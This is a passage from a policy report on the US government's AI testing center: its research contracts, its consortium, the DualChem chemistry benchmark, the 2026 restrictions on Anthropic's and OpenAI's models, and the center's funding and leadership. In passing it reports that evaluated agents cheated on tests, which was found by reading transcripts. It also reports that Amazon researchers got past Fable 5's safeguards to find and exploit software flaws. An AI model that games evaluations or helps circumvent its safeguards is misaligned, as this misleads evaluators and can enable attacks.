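Partners who do research with the center, rather than submit models to it, often sign a CRADA. Congress authorized these contracts so that federal laboratories could work with companies, universities and nonprofits on technology of all kinds. The contracts therefore cover patents at length, though patents matter less for AI tests than for a new sensor.

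NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009) explains that the agency can contribute staff, facilities and equipment but can't give its partner any funds. The partner can fund NIST's part of the work and may even cover its whole cost. If a company and the center built software that grades answers to chemistry questions, for example, the company could pay for all of it. That would be awkward if the center later used the software to grade the company's own models.

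Under NIST's standard contract, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), each side owns what its own employees invent, and the two share joint inventions. If a NIST scientist invented a better grading method, the company would have an option to license it, exclusively if it wished. The government could still use the method for free, but an exclusive license could stop other evaluators from using it, which would defeat much of the purpose of public testing. This risk is probably small, because most benchmarks consist of questions and data that nobody could patent.

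The company marks the information it considers proprietary, and NIST may use this only for the agreed research. NIST can protect it for up to five years, but may have to release some of it sooner under a court order or the Freedom of Information Act. Before either side publishes data from the project, the other has 30 days to check for trade secrets and inventions that still need a patent. Neither side can use this review to veto an embarrassing result. But either can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, so a company that disliked the center's findings could stop cooperating.

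### Testing without exchanging secrets

OpenMined, a nonprofit that signed a CRADA with CAISI in March 2026, tries to protect confidential information with software, whereas a CRADA protects it mainly through promises. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research on evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. One of OpenMined's tools, PySyft, lets researchers analyze information without seeing it or getting a copy, according to ExecutiveGov.

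Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model summarizes a hospital's patient records, but the hospital can't share them. The evaluator could write the test as a program and send it to the hospital. The hospital's staff would check the program, run it on their own computers, and send back only the scores.

A similar arrangement could help when the center has secret questions and the developer has a secret model. If the test ran on a computer that neither side fully controlled, the developer wouldn't see the questions and the center wouldn't need a copy of the model.

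The drawback is that evaluators who see only a score can't read the transcripts, and reading transcripts is how the center discovered that agents were cheating. They would also find it harder to notice a wrong answer key or a broken prompt. The two sides would have to agree on what the evaluator may inspect. The OpenMined agreement is for research, and the center may not be able to use such methods routinely for some time.

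### The consortium

Most of NIST's partners in this work belong to a consortium that it announced in November 2023 to support AISI. NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). NIST (2024) announced the first members that February. They included Amazon, Anthropic and Apple, as well as Bank of America, the AFL-CIO labor federation's technology institute (provisionally), and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that develops open models. The consortium later grew to more than 280 organizations.

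NIST had promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Its members first met in person in December 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that by May 2026 the agency had shared no public records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The members may have done useful work in private, but outsiders can't tell whether they did or which of the 280 organizations contributed.

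That month NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and called for new members. NIST now wants it to concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting American AI. Its six task groups cover the draft standard for AI testing, annotation for the ARIA program, gaps in the science of evaluation, templates for documenting AI systems, the weaknesses of language models in intelligence analysis, and chemical and biological security. NIST expected the work to resume in earnest in August 2026.

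Any organization with relevant expertise, products, data or models can apply, including foreign ones, and there is no deadline. NIST vets applicants and admits them first-come, first-served. This process is simple and hard to manipulate, but it does nothing to balance the membership between companies that sell AI and organizations affected by it.

The new terms also make it harder to find out how the work is going. NIST limits what members may say publicly about the consortium to one prescribed paragraph and asks them to submit op-eds for clearance, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*. It presumably wants to stop companies from advertising membership as a seal of approval, since the paragraph includes a statement that NIST does not endorse any product. But the limit also applies to a university researcher who thinks large companies are dominating a task group. NIST could forbid claims of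 endorsement and still let members describe and criticize the work.

### DualChem

The clearest example of a company helping to write a government test began in February 2025, when AISI and Scale AI agreed to develop evaluations together under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* describes Scale as primarily a supplier of training data and the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on AISI's behalf. The partners initially mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. Twenty months later, Scale published the partners' first joint benchmark, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem.

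In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, explained that the government chose the subject after Scale asked which area of national security to start with. Experts then curated 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Fenkell said the data is "held out", meaning developers can't train on it, but he didn't specify whether Scale, the center or both hold the questions.

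Earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests, which models can learn to recognize and refuse. DualChem asks realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, gave the example of asking how to synthesize a protein, because the same process could produce a useful material or a dangerous one.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. If each model tried each question once, a score on 600 questions would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about four points either way. The best models are therefore clearly better than the typical ones, but a gap of two or three points between models ranked next to each other could easily be due to chance.

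Turning these scores into an estimate of danger is harder. Sehwag said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model, but the benchmark scores only measure how well the models answer, so measuring uplift would take a separate study. A human baseline would also help, because a score of 67 percent would be much more worrying if working chemists averaged 60 percent on the same questions than if they averaged 95 percent.

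Scale also found that the models often rated the seriousness of dual-use questions differently from experts. The models usually answered a question even when they recognized that it might be dual-use. This isn't necessarily a failure, because chemists need answers to such questions in their daily work.

A more worrying result is that refusals didn't depend on the balance of risk and benefit. A well-designed model should refuse a high-risk question with little legitimate use more often than a low-risk question that is useful to many chemists, but Scale's team didn't find this pattern. But the finding depends on how the risks and benefits were rated, and outside chemists can't easily check those ratings while the questions are private.

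### Conflicts of interest

Scale AI has commercial ties to the industry whose models it tests. It refers to its "current partners in frontier model development" and offers customized evaluations to its customers. In June 2025, Meta, which develops AI models, bought a 49 percent stake in the company.

A test writer in this position could favor a customer without being dishonest. Suppose the same chemists write questions for a benchmark and training examples for a developer. The developer's model would be trained on similar problems and score higher, even if nobody leaked any questions. There is no public evidence that this happened with DualChem, and it isn't obvious which result a developer would want, since a high score shows skill at chemistry but also a greater potential for misuse. The center should still want to rule it out.

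Developers also have conflicts of interest. They supply the models, know best how to get good performance from them, and help write the evaluation methods. A company can sincerely want good tests and still prefer the ones its own models pass. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and has called for a stronger center. It also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write specifications for turning standards into practical assessments, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. When OpenAI first offered the government early access to its models, Schwartz warned in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* that the company's lobbying for favorable rules could undermine the institute's whole purpose.

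One company's choices about testing can also affect several governments. Scale offered to let developers test a model once and share the results with AI institutes around the world, and Scale AI (2025) announced a partnership with Korea's institute that October. This would avoid a lot of duplicated work, but if Scale's tests missed a danger, every institute that relied on them would miss it too.

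NIST's ordinary safeguards cover only part of the problem. A CRADA must not create a conflict of interest for NIST or its research staff, but this rule doesn't cover the partner's own conflicts. The standard contract also forbids partners to imply that NIST endorses their products. Fenkell proposes that companies build the tests while the government analyzes the results and makes the policy decisions. That would help, but companies would still make some of the most important decisions by choosing the questions, and officials can't correct for a bias they haven't noticed.

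Under the standard contract, data that a partner creates alone, at its own facilities and expense, can count as the partner's confidential information. If Scale wrote DualChem's questions that way, the center might not be free to pass them to another evaluator. NIST can change the terms for each partner, so Scale's agreement may differ.

The center could reduce these risks by having a second group write some of the questions and not showing those to Scale. If a model did much better on Scale's questions than on the others, officials would have a reason to investigate. The center could also ask its partners to publish a list of the tested companies that pay them, as medical researchers disclose payments from drug makers.

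In its 2025 announcement, Scale AI argued that the government can't do the testing alone, because an in-house system would be expensive and slow to build and would probably still fail to meet demand. The argument serves Scale's interests and doesn't hold for every test, since the center built PortBench and its simulated office suite itself. But the first benchmark took 20 months even with Scale's help, and chemistry is only one of the subjects the center has to cover. The center does seem to need partners, though they needn't all have the same commercial interests. It also has agreements with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit; and RAND.

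### Small firms, open models and universities

The five developers in the 2024 and 2026 announcements are all large. Scale promised that companies of any size could use the tests it developed with AISI and decide whether to share the results. This could help a start-up too small to get the center's attention, but the start-up would depend on a private company, possibly partly owned by a competitor, for access to a government-backed test.

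Small firms may also lose customers if they have no agreement. Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the agreements are "political insurance" for companies that buy AI, and that choosing a vendor without one is a "massive contagion risk". He probably exaggerates how much protection they offer, since, as he points out, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026 despite its partnership with the center. Buyers may still treat an agreement as a mark of quality, which would be unfair to a small developer that was never offered one. Published criteria for getting an agreement would help.

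Developers of open-weight models have the most to gain from testing before release, because they can't recall a model afterward. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* warns that compulsory testing could help large companies hold back open-source competitors, and favors free-market testing instead. The warning is reasonable, especially if developers get credit for safeguards that only a closed developer can operate, such as monitoring every user. Free-market testing is a less convincing alternative, because no single company has enough reason to pay for a test that all of them can trust.

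Universities can join the consortium or sign their own agreements with the center, as Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois have done. Some of the conditions are harder on academics than on companies. A partner has thirty days to review a paper, which is tolerable, but NIST can also withhold the results of its CRADA research for up to a year, or five in extraordinary cases, by which time a doctoral student would probably have left. An organization's contract must also name everyone who contributes to the consortium, even temporarily, so a professor who wants a student's help for a month must first have the contract amended.

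Checking DualChem independently is even harder, because outside researchers can't see the questions. The center and Scale could let a few outside chemists examine a sample under supervision, as statistical agencies do with confidential census records. OpenMined's software might eventually let them run their own analyses on the remaining questions.

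## Is testing before release still voluntary?

No federal law requires a developer to let the center test a model before release. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced one company to withdraw its newest models, and the White House asked another to limit a launch. Companies can still decline testing, but they can no longer be sure what will happen if they do.

### The June order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Roll Call (2026) reported that Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the signing because he didn't support parts of the order.

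The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered and give the government early access to it. The government and the developer then choose "trusted partners" to get the model next and use it to better secure critical infrastructure.

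Under the order, the government's access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the developer gives the model to the other trusted partners. News reports often describe this as 30 days before release, but if those partners then had the model for a month, the government could see it two months before the public did.

Only cyber abilities count toward the designation. A model that was excellent at designing toxins but mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although the center could still test it under its own agreements with developers.

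The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that under a voluntary review, major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and 30 days may be too short to find the dangers. The government would also hold sensitive details about many models in one place, which could attract spies and criminals.

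### Anthropic's models

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against hacking.

Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter had not explained the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

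The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same code. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

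On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and address them. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

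An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the export rules a "strained fit" for this purpose. The rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. But a model's future answers don't exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access alone doesn't count as an export. The department could have tried to control the model itself as a listed item, but in May 2025 the bureau rescinded the Biden-era rule that contained the listing for model weights.

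### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) identifies them as the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

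OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved these companies, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI told the government which companies were taking part. OpenAI added that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

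OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release after more testing. But a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The following week, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the administration had begun to dictate which organizations could use the newest models early. The White House again denied that it approves releases.

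### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials briefed a larger group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia, and the companies present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

The public has not seen the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

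The press has reported some of the content. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports one exemption in its headline. Cheaper open models are usually less capable, so the exemption may be reasonable, but it is safe only if a model's price is a good guide to how dangerous it is.

The secrecy may also keep firms that officials haven't briefed from volunteering for a review they know little about, according to people in the industry cited in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to the center because it has repeatedly tested models with the UK's AI Security Institute.

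Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Complaint* (2026) names the two White House offices, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export bureau, but not NIST. On 1 September the group asked the court to order faster processing of its requests, in its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month. In early November the administration declined to hand over key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

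### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the White House announced both an accord with the AI industry and the order that renamed AI "super intelligence". The vice president presented the administration's approach as working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. On 4 October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after a meeting with the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

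Neither announcement changed the center's six published tasks, and approving releases is not among them.

### What the center did

The center had a smaller part in these events than its mandate might suggest, at least on the public evidence:

| Event | The center's part | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June order | The order doesn't name the center; agencies must consult the director of NIST | Text of the order |
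| Restrictions on Anthropic | Tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards | Anthropic's account |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Tested the model before its wide release | One unnamed source, cited by Axios |
| August framework | Unknown, apart from the required consultation with NIST | Text of the order |

Consultation with NIST is limited, since the order doesn't list it among those the NSA director should consult when deciding whether a model is covered. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the group behind the framework as led by the NSA. The center's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the most consequential measurements are now classified and another agency is in charge of them.

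Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, Lutnick restricted a model whose original safeguards his own testing center rated highly. Anthropic doesn't say when the center tested the old safeguards, so Lutnick may have acted before he had the result. He may also have had other evidence. The center has published no report of its own on these tests, so the only available account comes from Anthropic, which benefited from them.

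### Does this amount to licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together let the president set the standards for new models, choose who gets them early, and decide when the public can use them. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system. OpenAI "voluntarily" limited its launch two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline, and Conner considers the threat obvious.

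People with quite different politics have reached similar conclusions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Citing Politico, Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that some AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation now consider his ad hoc approach worse than anything Biden proposed.

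The critics also fear favoritism. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delays a model that competes with one from a company the president's family has invested in. These cases are hypothetical, but the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Thierer worried about "politically unfavored actors" in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026).

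The administration replies that testing is voluntary, that companies decide on their own releases, and that the June order rules out licensing. This defense is fairly good for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI described a request and there is no public evidence of a legal order. It is weak for Anthropic, because Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that "a license will no longer be required" for the approved organizations, which means one had been required before. The license was for exporting the model, not releasing it, but the requirement caused American customers to lose access too.

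The disclaimer in the June order limits only what one section authorizes, and the order leaves the departments' other legal powers intact, so this could happen again. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system without a basis in statute. That may be right, but a lawsuit can take months, and GPT-5.6 was restricted for 13 days. A company in OpenAI's position would probably comply rather than sue, because its model could be out of date by the time it won.

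Anthropic hadn't refused testing, which fits Conner's account less well. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the Commerce Department still acted against the model. The episode therefore gives companies less reason to volunteer than a simple threat would, because cooperation offered no reliable protection.

Two cases within a month are also weak evidence of a permanent system. It seems more accurate to say that testing is voluntary but release is uncertain. No known rule requires developers to submit their models, but the government has shown that it can take a model off the market, and it hasn't published the conditions under which it would do so again.

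### Should test results affect releases?

There is a good case for connecting test results to release decisions. If the center found that a model let novices shut down hospital networks, most people would want someone to delay the release. Under the company agreements, the public can't tell whether anyone would delay it.

Pressure can also get underfunded testers access and help that they would otherwise struggle to obtain. After the June restrictions, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with government evaluators, and a large amount of computing power for the evaluators' research. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington during the testing of GPT-5.6.

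The main drawback is likely to be that developers become less candid with the center. Under the older arrangement, a developer that told the center about a weakness could expect help fixing it. Suppose a company now thinks there is a one in ten chance that the same report will lead to a 19-day withdrawal, about as long as Fable 5 was offline. The expected cost of reporting is almost two days of lost sales, plus whatever customers it loses for good. An honest company might still report a serious weakness, but it would have a reason to keep quiet about borderline ones, from which testers learn a lot.

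A release threshold would also change how companies test their models. A model might score 57 on a hacking benchmark with a basic setup and 63 with better tools and prompts. The developer has little reason to hide the higher score if nothing depends on it, but if a score of 60 triggers a government review, the developer has a reason not to try the better setup. The center would then have to run the test with better tools and prompts itself.

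Outside researchers face a similar problem. Amazon's report led to the withdrawal of a model that Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people used. Some researchers may therefore hesitate to report a minor jailbreak, while a competitor might be eager to report one.

So far this loss of candor is a prediction. There is no public evidence that companies have shared less with the center since June, and Anthropic has promised to share more. But Anthropic made that promise on the day the government lifted the controls, so the promise isn't a good guide to what companies will share when they have a choice.

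The center's neutrality is also at risk. The center wants companies and foreign governments to adopt its methods as ordinary measurement tools, but a European standards committee might reasonably distrust a test written by a body that also helps decide which American models Europeans can use. Classified thresholds make this worse because outsiders can't check that officials treat companies alike. Publishing the scores of a few older models for comparison would help without revealing the test questions.

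The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, wants to avoid these problems by keeping the center's testing voluntary. It endorses a proposal from Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which developers would share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, so that the government could prepare. The proposal would need no new law. The institute warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whoever inherits it, and the dispute over Anthropic makes that warning look prescient. But a voluntary system didn't prevent that dispute, in which the government used its existing export powers as a choke point.

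### Measuring and deciding

NIST has long set measurement standards without enforcing them. It publishes the technical requirements for gas pumps, while state and local inspectors test the pumps and can shut down inaccurate ones. A driver who thinks the inspector is corrupt can still trust the definition of a gallon. Aviation has a similar division. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules. By law, the board's reports cannot be used in lawsuits for damages, partly so that people will be frank with investigators.

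Under a similar division for AI, the center would measure a model's abilities and safeguards, and another official would decide whether to restrict it. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic's main argument was that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report. That is relevant but not sufficient, because a technique that gets past the safeguards on an easy task might also work on a hard one. An independent tester such as the center could try the technique on tasks that only the strongest models can do. If the technique failed on those tasks, the case for a withdrawal would be very weak.

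Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have started to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It is based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. These criteria are sensible, and scoring a jailbreak on them is mostly measurement. But companies benefit from low scores for their own models, so it would be better for a standards body to maintain the scale than a group of developers.

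The government already partly divides the work, but not in a way that protects the center. The NSA is in charge of the classified measurements and also decides which models are covered. The export bureau and NIST are separate agencies, but both answer to the Commerce Secretary, who can use the center's findings however he likes.

A better division would need published rules about what the center passes on. The center could send the results of a few agreed tests for dangerous abilities to the company and the official who decides on restrictions on the same day. It could report ordinary security holes only to the company for the first 30 days, unless someone was already exploiting them. The official would have to give written reasons for a restriction, and the company could challenge them in court.

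This wouldn't fully restore developers' candor, since they would know that some results might be used against them. The center would also keep some influence over the decision by choosing the tests. If the law set a limit of 60 on a benchmark and the center then made the questions easier, more models would exceed the limit. The deciding official should therefore set the limit after seeing how familiar models score, and review it whenever the test changes. Even so, the arrangement seems clearly better than one in which companies can't tell whether the center is acting as a laboratory or a licensing office.

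### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle much of this. It has never given the center a firm basis in law, so the Commerce Department could change its mandate without Congress. In 2024, committees in both houses approved bills to establish the center by statute, but neither passed.

Several later proposals concern testing:

- **Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356).** It would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service.
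- **Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026.** The Congressional Research Service described it in July as a discussion draft that covers transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. By August it had stalled in the House over whether to override state AI laws, according to Enterprise DNA, a training company.
- **Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act.** Members had introduced both by late summer 2026. Conner describes them as early attempts to deal with frontier risks and the government's power to restrict models.

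None of these bills appears to have become law by December 2026. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters would have to reintroduce them.

People agree more about what a law should contain than this record suggests. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review, and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The Congressional Research Service, which doesn't take sides, says Congress could keep the voluntary approach or require tests for certain models.

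A law that required testing but didn't name the tester could leave the center in its current position, since the president could give the work to the NSA. A law that made the center both tester and licensing authority would give it more power but make it less useful as a standards body. To get the benefits of separating testing from licensing, Congress would have to establish the center by statute, guarantee it access to the models, and give another body the power to restrict them.

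## Is the center independent and well resourced enough?

Even a testing body with no say over releases needs enough money to run good tests and enough freedom to report the results. The center has never had much money, and since spring 2026 the White House has reportedly become more involved in running it.

### What $10 million buys

The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. That sum is not guaranteed. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, which gives NIST at least $55 million for its AI work as a whole but gives the center "up to" $10 million, with no minimum.

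The center's appropriation was the same in 2024, when AISI was new. FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* reports that Representatives Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte had asked for another $10 million and didn't get it. Since then the center's work has grown to include evaluating Chinese models and advising on federal purchasing.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts the center's funding this year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. The loan amount matches an award to AISI in GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). Stevens called that award a one-time grant and wanted steady appropriations instead. Either way, temporary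 funding is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

| Budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| The center's 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million |
| The same, with half of the loan | About $15 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill | $20 million |
| The administration's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| The UK institute, from the ratios in the two articles | $80 to $90 million |
| Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | $100 million |

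The administration wants the center to grow. Its budget request includes $11 million more for evaluating American and foreign systems and $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The request would also pay for 34 new AI positions. In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) give the new total as $28 million, perhaps because they count a $0.9 million adjustment twice.

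But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $844 million to $729 million. Biotechnology measurement would lose about a third of its funding, and the center may need that expertise to judge biological risks. In November, after the new fiscal year had begun on 1 October, the Associated Press still gave the center's budget as $10 million.

Staff probably take up most of the center's money. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work in 2026, and only some belong to the center. The UK institute has more than three times the center's staff, according to Transformer. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, 40 people would use the whole appropriation and leave nothing for computing.

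Computing is expensive too. If one attempt at a long agent task costs $200, testing one model on 200 tasks, five times each, costs $200,000. Ten such evaluations would take a fifth of the appropriation. These costs make the center more dependent on computing power from the companies it tests.

The center can't compete with leading AI companies on pay. Most federal salaries stop at just under $200,000, and those companies pay experienced researchers far more. The center has still attracted good people. Transformer describes its technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. But people who have taken a large pay cut to do interesting work can easily leave if the work becomes frustrating.

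CAISI's access to classified work depends partly on other agencies. The June order gave the classified cyber benchmarks to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, as the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) pointed out in a letter to the White House. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

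The center produces a lot of guidance and assessments for its size, but its effect on American models is harder to see. Transformer points out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that the center found. The comparison may be unfair to the center, since companies choose what to disclose, and OpenAI has credited it with finding weaknesses in an earlier product. But with a third of the UK institute's staff, spread over six tasks, the center would probably find fewer vulnerabilities.

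### Directors

Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. NIST also shrank, so the center had fewer colleagues to call on. NIST's main research account went from 2,675 positions in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, though not all of them were filled.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer reports that people blamed the removal partly on the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. It is reasonable to object to a director who used to work for a company the center tests, but Burns's job at Anthropic was known before he started, and he could have recused himself from decisions about the company.

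His successor was Chris Fall, who said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential" to understanding frontier AI. Fall left in July after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Reuters that he had resigned, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). But Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, cited reports that the White House had ousted Fall too, so it is unclear whether he left by choice.

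Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer whom the Senate had confirmed as NIST's head in May, then became the center's acting director, and he still held both jobs in November. His Senate confirmation may give him more standing in Washington than someone who ran only the center would have. But he has to run NIST too, which has more than 2,700 positions. And a company negotiating a testing agreement can't know whether the next director will want the same terms.

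### Who gives the orders?

The center officially belongs to NIST, which answers to the Commerce Secretary, but the White House also seems to be involved in running it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes an October report by The Information, a technology news site. About six months before that report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The administration then planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

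In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't respond to specific questions about the center, so the details are uncertain. But the two news organizations describe much the same change.

The informality is a problem in itself. If Raman wants to publish a result and Cairncross doesn't, no public rule determines who decides. Congress may also find it harder to learn what happened, because one of Kratsios's two posts, Assistant to the President, allows him to give the president confidential advice, as the House Science Committee notes.

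The White House has also had upheavals. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a deepening clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over the response to advanced AI. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026) reported that morale in Cairncross's office had fallen sharply and some staff were considering leaving.

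Susie Wiles had coordinated AI policy for eight months as chief of staff, but she no longer held that job when The Information published *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. In October President Trump also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar. The center's officials could now plausibly receive instructions from Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross or Clayton.

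### What stopped appearing

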